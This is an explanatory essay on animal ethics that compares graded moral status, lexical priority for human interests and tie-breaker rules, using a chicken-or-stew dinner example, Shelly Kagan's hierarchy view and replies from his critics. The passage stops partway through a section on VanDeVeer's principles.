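# Counting Animals for Less: Graded Status, Lexical Priority and Tie-Breaker Schemes

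## What it means to count animals for less

Animal ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with what people owe to other animals. A very common position is that animals matter morally for their own sake, but less than humans do. Philosophers have turned this position into a decision rule in several ways. One gives animal welfare a reduced weight, another gives human interests strict priority, and a third lets animal suffering decide only when the options are equally good for humans.

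A cook can serve her friends a roast chicken from a factory farm or a bean stew. They would enjoy either dish, but they would enjoy the chicken slightly more. Suppose that buying the chicken leads a farm to raise one more bird, whose whole life is bad. The cook believes that a chicken counts for less than a person. What should she make?

Her belief leaves the question open. A bird's misery counts for less than a person's whether it counts for half as much, it counts for a millionth as much, or there is no exchange rate between the two. People who share the cook's belief draw opposite conclusions from it. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, defends the view that people have a higher moral status than animals, but he also calls the present treatment of animals a "moral horror" that nothing justifies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and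 Ethics* notes that people have used an unequal ranking of humans and animals to defend raising animals for food, experimenting on them and keeping them in zoos. Kagan remarks that saying animals count in a lesser way does not explain how they count.

### Counting at all, and counting for how much

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake. *Moral Status*, a chapter of the book *A Theory of Bioethics*, illustrates the idea with someone who beats a bird to death. The bird belongs to nobody, and nobody else will ever find out. The beating wrongs the bird if the bird has moral standing; otherwise, any objection to the beating has to concern some human being instead.

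Exclusion is the view that animal interests do not count in their own right. Someone who accepts it can still object to some treatment of animals for the sake of people. Harming a neighbour's dog, for example, damages the neighbour's property. Immanuel Kant, the best-known philosopher in this tradition, thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder in their dealings with other people. He held that people have duties regarding animals but owe those duties to humanity.

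An interest is something that makes a being's life go better or worse for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* takes the word to cover everything in which an animal has a stake, not just its felt preferences. Some philosophers count only pleasure and pain as interests, some count the satisfaction of preferences, and others count a longer list of goods such as play, bodily health and companionship. A car needs fuel but has no interest in it, because a car has no point of view from which things could go well or badly.

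Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with moral standing counts, though writers use the term inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses "moral status" for mattering at all, and notes that other writers call this "standing" or "considerability". Kagan separates mattering at all from how much or in what way a being matters, which is more useful when the dispute is about degree. The encyclopedia's entry on animals compares being morally considerable to showing up on a moral radar screen, where the strength of the signal is a separate matter.

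Equal consideration is the view that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. Its best-known defender is Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose *Animal Liberation* did much to start the modern debate. Kagan calls it unitarianism because on this view there is only one moral status. Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. Nobody owes a cat a formal education, for example, because a cat has no interest in one. The view is also compatible with different moral theories. A utilitarian, who wants to bring about the greatest balance of good over bad, can accept it, and so can someone who believes in rights that forbid harming the innocent even for a better outcome.

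The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the label "direct but unequal" for the wide range of theories between exclusion and equal consideration. All of these theories give animals moral standing, but they also favor humans in some way that equal consideration does not allow. Graded status, lexical priority and tie-breaker schemes are all of this kind. Even the tie-breaker, the least generous of the three to animals, differs from exclusion. Suppose two dinners are equally good for every human being concerned, but one of them involves a miserable bird. A person who accepts the tie-breaker has a reason to prefer the other dinner, while a person who accepts exclusion does not.

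### More at stake, or more weight for the same stake

Most people would save a human from a burning house before saving a mouse. That choice is weak evidence about moral status, because people could make it for two quite different reasons.

One reason is that the human has more to lose. Death deprives a typical adult of many years of enjoyments, relationships and unfinished projects, while a mouse loses much less good. Suppose, for illustration, that the person would lose 1,000 units of welfare and the mouse 5. Equal consideration then favours the person by 200 to 1 without discounting the mouse's welfare. *Moral Status* applies the same reasoning to liberty. Confinement to a single house harms a healthy adult human more than it harms a healthy cat, because the human usually has plans and relationships that depend on going out.

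The other possible reason is that the same amount of welfare counts for more when it belongs to a human. Suppose a person and a mouse are in equally intense pain for the same length of time, and there is one dose of a painkiller that would work equally well on either, with no further consequences. Equal consideration gives no reason to prefer the person. Graded status does, because it counts the same amount of welfare for more in a being of higher moral status. Kagan calls this kind of view hierarchy, but he also uses the term for views on which people have rights that animals lack, or stronger versions of the same rights.

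These two reasons correspond to two quantities. Capacity for welfare is how well or badly a being's life can go. A status weight is the number by which someone who accepts graded status multiplies a being's welfare, with a human person set at 1. If the mouse in the fire has a status weight of 0.1, its 5 units count as half a unit, and the ratio in the person's favour rises from 200:1 to 2,000:1. It is easy to reach the second figure by accident, by counting the richness of human lives twice, first as a larger stake and then, without a separate argument, as a higher status weight.

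An individual's capacity for welfare also differs from the amount of welfare at stake in a given case. The chicken may have a far smaller capacity than the cook's friends, but nearly all of its welfare depends on the menu, and almost none of theirs does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's moral status from the strength of our reasons to save it or not to kill it. Singer and the philosopher Jeff McMahan both think, on different grounds, that death is very bad for ordinary adult humans and not very bad for most animals. This gives us a much stronger reason to save a person than a rabbit, but it doesn't show that the person has higher status. McMahan does believe that their statuses differ, but he needs other arguments for that. Similarly, it may be worse for a parent to kill her own child than a stranger's, but nobody infers that the two children differ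 in status.

### Three formulas

H stands for the total welfare of the humans a choice affects, and A for the total welfare of the animals it affects. Both are measured on the same scale, before any discount for status.

**Graded status** is a weighted sum. The best option is the one with the highest value of

H + wA

where w is the status weight, somewhere between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the formula becomes equal consideration in its utilitarian form, and at w = 0 it becomes exclusion. A single w is a simplification. Kagan thinks that dogs have a higher status than fish, so a fuller version would give each group of animals its own weight and add up the results.

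**Lexical priority** is a ranking in which no amount of a lower consideration can outweigh any amount of a higher one. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words: the second letter matters only between words that share the first. To compare options x and y, compare H first:

x is better than y if H(x) > H(y); if H(x) = H(y), x is better than y if A(x) > A(y).

**The tie-breaker** is a rule under which animal interests decide only between options that are equally good for humans:

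find the options with the highest H; if there is more than one, choose the one with the highest A.

Taken literally, lexical priority and the tie-breaker always pick the same option. They differ only once their defenders adjust them. Those who favour lexical priority tend to ask which human interests deserve to come first, while the main question for the tie-breaker is how close to equal two options must be to count as tied.

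All three formulas rank options by welfare and leave out rights. A person could combine any of them with a rule that forbids certain acts regardless of the welfare totals. *Moral Status* takes a similar approach, starting from equal consideration. It counts comparable interests equally but holds that only some beings have rights that protect them from sacrifice for the greater good.

### Three settings

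Three settings determine what each scheme recommends, as the dinner example shows. Suppose that choosing the chicken over the stew adds 2 units to H and subtracts 50 from A.

The weight, w, matters most under graded status. The chicken dinner is better than the stew if 2 is more than 50w, so the verdict changes at w = 0.04. Someone who gives a chicken a weight of 0.01 should serve the chicken, and someone who gives it 0.1 should serve the stew. The number of chickens also matters. At a weight of 0.01, one chicken's suffering does not outweigh the friends' extra pleasure, but the suffering of five does.

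A lexical rule places a set of human interests, the upper tier, above all animal interests, so its results depend on which interests that tier includes. If it includes every human interest, the friends' slight preference for chicken takes priority over the bird's life, and would take priority over the lives of any number of birds. But a defender of human priority might include only weightier interests, such as survival and health. If U is the part of human welfare that belongs to the upper tier and L is the rest, the rule compares U first and, where U is equal, compares L + wA. Supposing that both dinners are equally healthy, U is equal and the pleasure of the meal falls into L, so a weighted sum decides between them. A lexical rule with a narrow upper tier therefore needs a weight too. There is also substantial dispute about which interests belong in the upper tier.

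A ranking can be lexical without favouring humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which crucial interests always override important ones, important interests override replaceable ones, and trivial interests come last, whoever has them. On that ranking, an animal's interest in not suffering overrides a person's interest in eating the animal when other food is available. The scheme here gives humans priority because its upper tier contains only human interests.

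Exact ties are rare, since almost any two options differ a little in cost, taste or convenience. The tie-breaker's results therefore depend on its tolerance band, which is the largest difference in human benefit that it treats as a tie. If the band has width d, the cook rules out every option whose H is more than d below the best, then picks the remaining option with the highest A. She serves the chicken if the band is 1 unit wide and the stew if it is 3. Within the band, the human difference doesn't count at all, however little the animals stand to gain, and this is one source of the problems that near-ties cause.

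The first two settings have rough counterparts in the literature on moral status. Dick Timmer, a philosopher at TU Dortmund University, argues that degrees of status can vary along two dimensions: how weighty the reason is to protect a being's rights and interests, and which of its rights and interests count as morally significant. The second dimension is close to reach, but it concerns which of a chicken's interests count, while the upper tier concerns which human interests take priority over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a status that includes a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it. In the formulas, that amounts to leaving the loss of the bird's future out of A. The tolerance band differs from the other two settings because it only determines how finely to measure the human side.

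With these figures, each of the three schemes can recommend either dinner:

| View | Setting | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | A left out | Chicken |
| Tie-breaker | No tolerance band | Chicken |
| Tie-breaker | Band of 3 units | Stew |
| Lexical priority | Every human interest in the upper tier | Chicken |
| Lexical priority | Only survival and health in the upper tier, w = 0.1 below it | Stew |
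| Graded status | w = 0.01 | Chicken |
| Graded status | w = 0.1 | Stew |
| Equal consideration | w = 1 | Stew |

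## Graded moral status: Kagan's account and its critics

The fullest defence of graded status is Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (Oxford University Press, 2019). *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* is his overview of it. Kagan calls the book a sketch. He explores how graded status would change familiar moral principles but gives no figure for how much a dog or a chicken counts. He rests the view on a short abstract argument and on judgments about particular cases, and his critics have mostly focused on the cases.

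### Why status might come in degrees

Kagan's abstract argument has two premises. The first is that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, so some individuals have more of them or have them in a more developed form. The second is that individuals with more of those features count for more, unless there is some special explanation for why they shouldn't. Kagan concludes that people have a higher status than animals, and some animals a higher status than others.

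Kagan bases moral status on psychological features. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) explain that he looks to the capacity for pleasure and pain and to agency, which he defines broadly as having preferences and desires and acting on them. A dog feels pain and pursues goals, so it has moral standing. A person has more agency than a dog because a person can make plans for the next ten years and a dog can't.

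Kagan's argument depends mainly on the premise that having more of a relevant feature means having more status. But a feature that comes in degrees often determines something that doesn't. People vary in age, for example, yet everyone old enough to vote gets one vote. A defender of equal consideration can treat moral status the same way, so that any being that can suffer qualifies and its interests then count as much as anyone's. She can add that richer capacities already make a difference, because they increase how much a being has to gain or lose. Kagan's premise allows for special explanations of this kind, but he thinks that judgments about cases count against her explanation.

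Brouwer and van der Deijl also question whether agency gives a being moral standing. Kagan thinks something can have beliefs and desires without feeling anything, because he defines both by their role in producing behaviour. He would therefore grant moral standing to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, even if it felt nothing. Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that by this definition a thermostat also has beliefs and desires, since it registers the temperature and acts to change it. Kagan told them that the definition could require more complex representations and responses than those of a thermostat or a plant. They doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity.

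This dispute matters for animals because Kagan's grades of status depend partly on grades of agency. If only the capacity to feel gives a being standing, he needs another reason to think a better planner's pain counts for more.

### Equal toothaches

Suppose a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches and you can cure only one of them. Kagan, whose example echoes one by the philosopher Jean Kazez, thinks it would be better to cure the person. If both have the same amount of welfare at stake, equal consideration can't explain that judgment, but graded status can, because it multiplies each benefit by the recipient's status weight.

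Suppose, for illustration only, that a dog has a weight of 0.3 and a person has a weight of 1. Relieving 10 units of the person's pain then has a value of 10, while relieving 10 units of the dog's pain has a value of 3. Relieving the dog's pain would take priority over relieving the person's 10 units only if the dog were in more than 33 units of pain.

It is hard to ensure that the two toothaches are equal. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, points out that toothache disrupts a person's friendships and projects, while a mouse has less to miss. People who favour the person may simply be assuming, correctly, that the person has more to lose. In Lloyd's cleaner case, a person walking along doing nothing in particular stubs her toe, and so does a dog. The pains are equally intense and brief. Neither the person nor the dog expects the pain, and both forget it at once.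 Lloyd thinks these pains matter equally, and he would prevent the dog's first if it were slightly worse.

When Lloyd first described the case to him, Kagan shared Lloyd's intuition. He later wrote that he was inclined to think the person's pain counts for more, but that this intuition was weaker than the one about toothache. One would expect this if the toothache intuition came partly from the ways a toothache harms a person besides the pain.

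Lloyd acknowledges that the stubbed-toe example doesn't refute graded status. Status might matter only for serious harms, or it might matter more as harms get worse. He gives a formula for the second possibility, in which a pain of size h in a being of status m has a disvalue of (1 + ε)^(mh), where ε is a small positive number. If ε = 0.01, 1 unit of pain has a disvalue of 1.010 for a person (m = 1) and 1.003 for a dog (m = 0.3). At 500 units, the figures are about 145 and 4.4. Someone who accepts this formula can treat the stubbed toes as practically equal and still give a gravely ill person much higher priority than a gravely ill dog. But they need some reason for choosing the formula other than that it fits the cases.

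### Counting the same capacity twice

Kagan bases status largely on psychological capacities, and much the same capacities determine how much welfare a being can have. Suppose a dog's capacity for welfare is 0.3 of a person's, so that if each lost everything, the dog would lose 30 units and the person 100. If the dog's status weight is also 0.3, its loss counts as 9. The person's loss then outweighs the dog's by about 11 to 1, instead of about 3 to 1. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that this counts the same capacities twice. They consider this unfair, and also unnecessary because the person already has more to lose.

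Brouwer and van der Deijl think the capacities are irrelevant when they don't affect the stakes. If a villain forced you to divide a fixed amount of pain between a person and an animal, and both would forget it straight afterwards, why should the person's ability to appreciate fine art, which the animal lacks, affect how much the pain matters?

A defender of graded status can answer that how much a being loses is a different question from how much a loss of that size matters, and that the same fact can bear on both. A surgeon's training, for example, affects both how well an operation is likely to go and how much blame she deserves if she botches it. Kagan allows status to depend on agency as well as on capacity for welfare, although he thinks the two would give similar results. So multiplying twice isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is one for someone who chose the status weight by thinking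 about how rich a dog's life is, because her weight of 0.3 is then already an estimate of the dog's capacity for welfare.

### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument against equal consideration concerns fairness. Many people care about how welfare is spread as well as how much of it there is. If men were extremely well off and women extremely badly off, that would be troubling whatever the total. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, sets out the principles that Kagan uses to capture this concern:

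- Egalitarianism: it is objectionable for one group to be much worse off than another.
- Prioritarianism: a benefit does more good the worse off its recipient is.
- Sufficientarianism: it is a priority to bring everyone up to a decent minimum.
- Desert: individuals should have as much welfare as they deserve.

Someone who accepts equal consideration has to apply these principles to animals without adjustment. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach at most 10 and a human's can reach 100. A particular mouse is at 9 and a particular human is at 10. The mouse has nearly the best life a mouse can have, while the human is in a desperate state. If you can give either of them one more unit of welfare, a rule that favours the worse off requires you to help the mouse, because 9 is less than 10.

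One way to give priority to the worse off is to take the square root of each being's welfare before adding. The mouse's extra unit then counts for more, since it adds √10 − √9, or about 0.162, while the human's adds √11 − √10, or about 0.154. A decent minimum also ranks the mouse first. If the minimum is 50 for everyone, the mouse is 41 units short and the human is 40 short, and nothing will ever bring the mouse up to 50.

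Most animals have much less welfare than most people. Kagan infers that if equal consideration were true, we ought to shift resources from people in general to mice, snakes, birds and frogs, for example by leaving out expensive cheeses for the mice. He finds this absurd, and since he also thinks some distributive principle must be right, he rejects equal consideration.

Kagan applies distributive principles to animals but adjusts them for status. The decent minimum for a mouse might be 5 units of welfare rather than 50. A mouse at 9 would then have no complaint, and a mouse at 3 would be only 2 units short. Perhaps people also deserve more welfare just because they are people. For principles that compare how well off two beings are, one could divide each being's welfare by its status weight. A mouse at 9 with a weight of 0.1 then has an adjusted level of 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90, compared with 10 for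 the human, so the human takes priority.

Brouwer and van der Deijl agree that putting cheese for mice first would be absurd, but they deny that equal consideration requires it. The example above fixes the benefit at one unit, while real benefits vary in size. Suppose $10 buys either a piece of cheese, which takes the mouse from 9 to 10, or a malaria net, which takes the human from 10 to 40. On the square-root measure, the net adds about 3.16, roughly twenty times as much as the cheese. The mouse gets a little priority for being worse off, but the human gains 30 units and the mouse only one.

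They also suggest that people can be worse off than mice can, because people remember past suffering and dread future suffering. Nobody knows how to do much for a mouse, since giving it cheese might disturb its habitat and making its life safer might harm other animals.

Brouwer and van der Deijl admit that their reply may not work for sufficientarianism. If the minimum is 50, a person at 60 has no urgent claim, while every mouse permanently has one. The reply that appeals to practical limits would also weaken if somebody discovered a cheap way to make mice much happier, because the demand that Kagan finds absurd would then be harder to avoid.

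Brouwer and van der Deijl would be less troubled by that than Kagan is. They are surprised that he objects to excessive demands, since he argued in an earlier book, *The Limits of Morality*, that morality requires people to do far more good than they think, and that they should change how they live rather than deny this.

### Elves and Greenland sharks

Crummett reads Kagan's argument differently. Apart from what anyone ought to do for mice in practice, Kagan also says he can't take seriously the idea that the gap between mice and people is objectionable in itself. Crummett shares that reaction but denies that it is evidence about moral status, because people react the same way to gaps between beings of equal status.

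His example is the elves of fantasy fiction, who have roughly the same psychological capacities as humans and so, on Kagan's view, roughly the same status. Elves also live for many centuries, which makes humans far worse off over a whole life. Yet readers don't think that elvish society should discriminate heavily in favour of humans to make up for it. An elf philosopher could borrow Kagan's reasoning: if humans were the equals of elves, their short lives would be a grave injustice; their short lives clearly aren't a grave injustice; so humans must have a lower status.

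Greenland sharks provide a real case. They live for an estimated three to five hundred years, while mice live for one or two. Crummett supposes that the two species have similar minds, and says another pair would serve if they don't. If a zookeeper could improve either the sharks' habitat or the mice's, and the sharks would benefit much more, few people would think the mice's short lives gave her a strong reason to choose them. A difference in status can't explain this judgment, because the two species have the same status on these assumptions.

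Crummett attributes this to a tendency to disregard inequalities that come from nature rather than from anyone's conduct. The gap in life expectancy between black and white Americans is objectionable because racism causes it, but hardly anyone objects that some people have genes for a long life. If elves lived longer because they kept the necessary resources from humans, readers would object to that too.

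Philosophers disagree about whether the tendency to accept natural inequalities is justified. Luck egalitarians want to correct for disadvantages beyond a person's control, while social egalitarians want to end oppression and aren't troubled by natural differences. Crummett's argument works on either view. If the tendency is justified, the natural gap between people and mice is unobjectionable even if they have equal status. If it isn't, people's relaxed attitude to the gap is unreliable, and Kagan can't use it as evidence that their status differs.

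Kagan could try to avoid this problem by adopting sufficientarianism specifically, since elves, humans, sharks and mice might all be above the minimum for beings of their status. Crummett answers that the argument would then depend on one controversial principle and on a coincidence. Elves would think an elf who died at eighty had been denied a decent life, but people don't think that about a human who dies at eighty. Elves and humans have the same capacities and therefore the same minimum, so one of these judgments must be wrong, and there is no obvious reason to trust the human one.

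A defender of Kagan might say instead that elves and humans are about equally well off at any given moment, whereas mice and humans are not. If fairness concerns moments rather than whole lives, the elves are no problem for his view. But a momentary account of fairness couldn't explain what is wrong with a racial gap in life expectancy.

### Rights that vary in strength

Status can affect what people may do to a being as well as how much its welfare is worth. Kagan imagines Tom, a castaway who has to kill fish to survive. As Elmore (2022) explains in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, if a fish has the same right to life as a person and the right is absolute, Tom must starve. Many philosophers accept that a large enough benefit can override a right. But for people the benefit has to be very large, or it would be permissible for surgeons to kill one healthy patient to save five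 others with her organs. If fish had rights of the same strength, Tom would probably still have to starve.

Kagan lets the threshold vary with status. In a version that Lloyd describes, nobody may inflict a harm of size h unless doing so produces a benefit of at least m × h, where m is proportional to the victim's status. If m is 1,000 for a person, it is 300 for a dog with a status weight of 0.3 and 50 for a fish with a weight of 0.05. Suppose that death harms the fish by 2 units, and that eating it benefits Tom by 1,000 units because it keeps him alive until he is rescued. Tom may eat the fish, since the benefit has to reach only 100 units. If the fish had a person's status, the benefit would have to reach 2,000 units, and Tom could not eat it.

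Lloyd, who accepts equal consideration, thinks ordinary intuitions support graded rights better than they support graded welfare. Many people would forbid killing one person to save five with her organs, but would allow killing one rabbit to save five. The ratio of lives is the same in both cases, so the contrast doesn't come from a difference in stakes. Graded rights also have a clearer rationale. If rights protect a being's ability to direct its own life, a being with less of that ability might well have weaker rights.

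Some philosophers would reserve rights for people and leave the treatment of animals to a calculation of overall welfare. Kagan thinks this distinction is too sharp, because many animals have some degree of whatever gives people rights, such as agency or autonomy.

### A handful of levels

If moral status depends on psychological capacities, ordinary adults should differ in status because their capacities differ. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He finds it fairly reassuring that these differences are trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly, so people can ignore them in practice. But he knows that many people will reject the idea that one adult counts for even slightly less than another. He also rejects letting status level off only within the human range, because he sees nothing special about that range.

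Kagan's more ambitious answer starts from the limits of moral agents. Many moral theories derive moral rules from something more basic. A rule consequentialist, for example, thinks the right rules are those that would have the best results. Practical realism, as he calls it, is the idea that we should assess possible rules on realistic assumptions about what people can know and bring themselves to do. A rule with a hundred levels of status would work badly because people would keep putting animals on the wrong level, so a few broad levels would work better.

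Kagan calls the result limited hierarchy. Status stays flat over a wide range of capacities and then jumps, and all ordinary adults fall on one level. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, stresses that on this account ordinary adults really do have equal status and are not just treated as equals for convenience.

Kagan expects no more than about half a dozen levels. He offers this grouping only as an illustration, and says that he knows too little about animals' capacities to draw the lines himself:

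| Level | Kagan's examples |
|---|---|
| Persons | Ordinary adult humans |
| Most intelligent animals | Dolphins, whales, squid, great apes |
| Highly intelligent animals | Dogs, pigs, parrots |
| Midlevel animals | Rabbits, cows, squirrels |
| Lower animals | Other birds, fish, reptiles |
| Lowest animals | Insects, spiders |

Under Kagan's scheme, people would normally assign an animal's moral status by its species or by some larger biological group. Kagan thinks this would usually be more accurate than judging each animal individually, since most people underestimate what animals can think and feel. There would be exceptions for clear cases. If a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a creature that wrote poetry and discussed its plans for next summer, it should have a person's status even though it would still be a dog.

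It is unclear where chickens rank. In the grouping above they fall under "other birds", level with fish and below rabbits. Later in the essay Kagan puts them with rabbits and mice, above fish. The later passage reports what he takes most people to believe, so it needn't contradict the earlier one, and he treats neither as settled. But this leaves two possible levels for chickens, and Kagan gives no number for either.

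Kagan concedes that, under practical realism, if people were bad enough at telling minds apart, the best rules might have one level of status for people and one for all animals, or a single level for everyone, which would be equal consideration. He thinks this is too pessimistic about human judgment. He also leaves for another occasion how any basic moral theory would produce graded status.

### Sharper observers and superior beings

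Ouyang objects that practical realism makes a being's status depend on who ranks it. Two men, Peter and Luka, might both have a status of 1 in the human system, while aliens who could reliably tell apart more than 100,000 levels of status would give Peter 1.1 because his mind is slightly better than Luka's. If both systems are true, Peter has two statuses at once.

The two systems can also conflict. Suppose a doctor can save only one of the men, and Luka's future contains 1.05 units of welfare while Peter's contains 1. In the human system she should save Luka, because 1.05 is more than 1. In the alien system she should save Peter, because 1.1 × 1 is more than 1.05. Ouyang finds it implausible that both conclusions are correct.

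Our own descendants could be in the aliens' position. If they become much better at measuring minds, the best rules for them might take into account the differences between ordinary adults. Ouyang concludes that practical realism at best postpones the problem of normal variation.

Ouyang grants that not everyone finds this kind of relativism implausible. Rule consequentialists already expect the right rules to depend on who has to follow them, and they could tell the doctor to follow the rules that suit doctors of her own species. The objection is more serious for people who believe that all adults are equal because of something about them. They will not want equality to depend on how poorly humans can tell one another apart.

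If greater capacities bring higher moral status, beings with far greater capacities than ours would count for more than we do. If such a being had a weight of 4, relieving its headache would be worth four times as much as relieving an equally painful headache of ours. Kagan finds this possibility humbling but acceptable. It would be hard for him to reject it, since anyone who discounts a dog's pain because the dog has a simpler mind should expect the same treatment from a being with a more complex one. Under equal consideration, beings with more to gain and lose would still usually come before us, just as we usually come before mice, but they would have no advantage when the stakes were equal.

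### Humans with severe cognitive impairments

Some humans have such severe cognitive impairments that their mental capacities resemble those of a dog or a cow. Lloyd argues that this poses a dilemma for anyone who gives people a higher status than animals. If status depends on an individual's actual capacities, these humans have a much lower status than other humans, which most people find unacceptable. If status depends on something else, that basis is likely to be so remote from the individual's own abilities that it is hard to see why it matters.

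Membership of the human species is an obvious candidate. Lloyd asks why the abilities typical of someone's species should matter more than her own. Suppose gene editing splits humanity into A-humans and B-humans, who can no longer interbreed but are otherwise alike. By coincidence, every A-human in the next generation has a severe cognitive impairment, and so do a few B-humans. If status depends on what is typical of a species, the impaired A-humans have lower status than B-humans with exactly the same impairment. Lloyd thinks this is plainly wrong.

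Kagan appeals instead to modal personhood, the fact that an individual could have been a person. A "person" here is a being with capacities such as rationality and self-consciousness, whatever its species. A woman who suffered brain damage in a car accident would be a person today if the accident hadn't happened. Someone with a genetic impairment would have been a person if her genome had been slightly different, though some philosophers deny that she could have had a different genome and still been the same individual. A dog would have been a person only if things had been very different. Kagan thinks that the closer the possibility, the more it raises an individual's status, so he ranks severely impaired humans above animals with similar minds. He also thinks that potential raises status, so he ranks newborn babies above animals with similar abilities.

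Kagan first proposed that modal personhood matters in a 2015 lecture on speciesism, which is giving animals' interests less weight because of their species. Several philosophers published replies. Lloyd reports that David DeGrazia compared moral status to an American football score, which should depend on the field goals a team scored, not those it could have scored. Kagan said he would be more comfortable if he could explain why modal personhood matters instead of just appealing to intuition.

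Singer replies in *Why Speciesism Is Wrong*. Brouwer and van der Deijl quote his claim in *Animal Liberation* that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad whether humans or animals feel them. On that view, an impaired human's pain already counts in full, so modal personhood isn't needed to give it more weight.

Luck might supply the missing explanation, since it seems wrong that an accident could deprive someone of most of her moral status. Lloyd considers this defence and argues that coming close to a better outcome doesn't matter enough morally to support it. If one poor child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, and another's family has been poor for generations, the first child came much closer to being rich, but she has no stronger claim to help.

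The defence also fails to explain why luck should matter in only one direction. If a genetic fluke gave a dog a human mind, Kagan would give it full status, even though it could easily have been an ordinary dog. Kagan has called this asymmetry puzzling. His view also has a strange result for ordinary dogs. If a treatment that made puppies more intelligent came into general use, a dog that missed it because of a mix-up at the vet's would have a higher status than if nobody had invented the treatment.

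Modal personhood reduces the problem but does not remove it. Kagan accepts that the most severely impaired humans may have a somewhat lower status than other people, because he finds the alternatives even less plausible. Practical realism might raise their status further, because people may be incapable of treating impaired humans no better than animals and are not good at identifying humans who fall just short of being persons. The best rules might therefore give full status to all but the most extreme cases. Lloyd doubts that practical realism could achieve this without modal personhood, since a level broad enough to include a human with a dog's capacities would also include dogs.

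Equal consideration also has drawbacks. On Lloyd's version, a baby born without a cerebrum has no moral standing, because it can't be conscious. And if typical adults usually have more at stake than severely impaired adults, equal consideration combined with consequentialism will often favour the typical adults. Lloyd finds this much easier to accept than graded status without modal personhood, since helping someone because she has more to lose is different from counting the same loss for less because of who suffers it.

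### Whether to trust the intuitions

The toothache case and the argument from distribution both depend on what strikes people as obvious or absurd. Jeff Sebo, whose review of Kagan's book Elmore discusses, argues that such reactions are unreliable when they concern animals. People may underestimate what animals can do, be biased towards their own species, and be unwilling to make the radical changes that taking animals seriously would require.

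Ouyang explains the reaction to the argument from distribution more specifically. Powerful people generally find it absurd that they should give up most of what they have. An emperor of ancient China would have found it absurd that he should share his wealth with ordinary people, but his reaction would have been no evidence that he was right. Humans have more power over animals than emperors had over their subjects, and find animals harder to understand. Animals also can't organise protests or hold anyone to account. Ouyang infers that the bias is probably stronger against animals than against powerless humans, and harder to correct. Lloyd suspects a similar bias in people who think that a dog's stubbed toe matters less than a person's. He finds it easier to imagine being another human than being a dog, and therefore easier to sympathise with humans.

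Elmore defends Kagan, arguing that a careful philosopher may be able to overcome even a widespread bias and noting that Kagan condemns the way people now treat animals. Elmore adds that animal ethicists form a subculture with entrenched ideas, so critics of graded status could be biased too. He thinks someone who worried enough about social influences would give up judgments that people are perfectly able to make.

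The charge of bias is strongest against the judgment that redistributing resources to animals would be absurd, because that judgment benefits the people who make it. But Ouyang concedes that discrediting this judgment doesn't show that people ought to redistribute on a large scale. Kagan's critics also rely on intuitions, especially when they insist that severely impaired humans have the same status as everyone else. The abstract argument doesn't depend on a reaction to any particular case, but without the cases it creates only a presumption in favour of graded status.

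Someone who takes the charge of bias seriously could keep graded status and raise animals' weights to allow for it. But she would have to rely on some of the same intuitions to decide how far to raise them, and a small difference in weight can change the verdict when a choice affects very large numbers of animals.

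## Lexical priority for human interests

Graded status doesn't settle cases involving chickens until someone assigns chickens a weight, and Kagan doesn't assign one. A lexical rule avoids this problem for whatever it ranks first. If a person's life comes before any number of chickens, nobody has to work out how many chickens it is worth.

### Rawls's definition

The American political philosopher John Rawls made the term familiar in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Whitfield's *The Priority of Liberty* quotes his definition of a lexical order, which "requires us to satisfy the first principle in the ordering" before we move on to the second, and the second before we consider the third.

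Without priority rules, people have to balance their principles by intuition. Suppose a society accepts two principles: produce the greatest total satisfaction, and distribute satisfaction equally. Two citizens can accept both and still disagree about which policies are just, because one gives more weight to equality. Rawls grants that people may never eliminate these intuitive judgments, but he calls a theory that leaves the weights to intuition "half a conception" of justice.

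Under graded status, parallel straight lines connect equally good options on a graph with animal welfare (A) on the horizontal axis and human welfare (H) on the vertical axis. If animal welfare has a weight of w = 0.1, for example, an option with H = 100 and A = 0 is exactly as good as one with H = 99 and A = 10. A lexical ranking with every human interest in the upper tier has no such lines. Any option at H = 100 is better than any option at H = 99, however much better the second is for animals.

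No fixed weight reproduces this ranking in every case. At w = 0.001, one unit of human welfare outweighs 900 units of animal welfare but not 1,100. At w = 0, animal welfare can't break ties between options that are equally good for people.

Rawls was writing about justice in human societies. His final list of principles, reproduced in the course notes in Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2024* (2024), ranks equal basic liberties ahead of the principles for social and economic inequalities. A society that follows the list may not give up basic liberty for wealth. Cooter (1989), in *Rawls's Lexical Orderings are Good Economics*, stresses that this ban holds however small the loss of liberty and however large the benefit. He also notes that economists don't find such preferences when they study what consumers buy.

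Rawls's first principle covers only basic liberties. A society can secure these for everyone and then turn to the next principle. But a society that tries to make human welfare as high as possible will never finish, because people could nearly always be slightly better off. If that aim comes first, animal welfare will almost never affect a decision. So a lexical rule gives animals a practical role only if its upper tier leaves out many of the things people want.

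### Which human interests come first

The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer compared five principles for conflicts between humans and animals in his 1979 paper *Interspecific Justice*. Sencerz (2023) explains all five in *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals* and defends the one VanDeVeer preferred.

VanDeVeer sorts interests by how much a creature depends on them. A creature has a basic interest in whatever it needs to function in the minimal way normal for its species, such as food, oxygen and freedom from prolonged, intense pain. It has a serious interest in anything it could survive without, but only with difficulty or with some loss of well-being. VanDeVeer's examples are a pet for a lonely child and flight for an eagle. It has a peripheral interest in things that merely help it thrive, such as toys for a dog.

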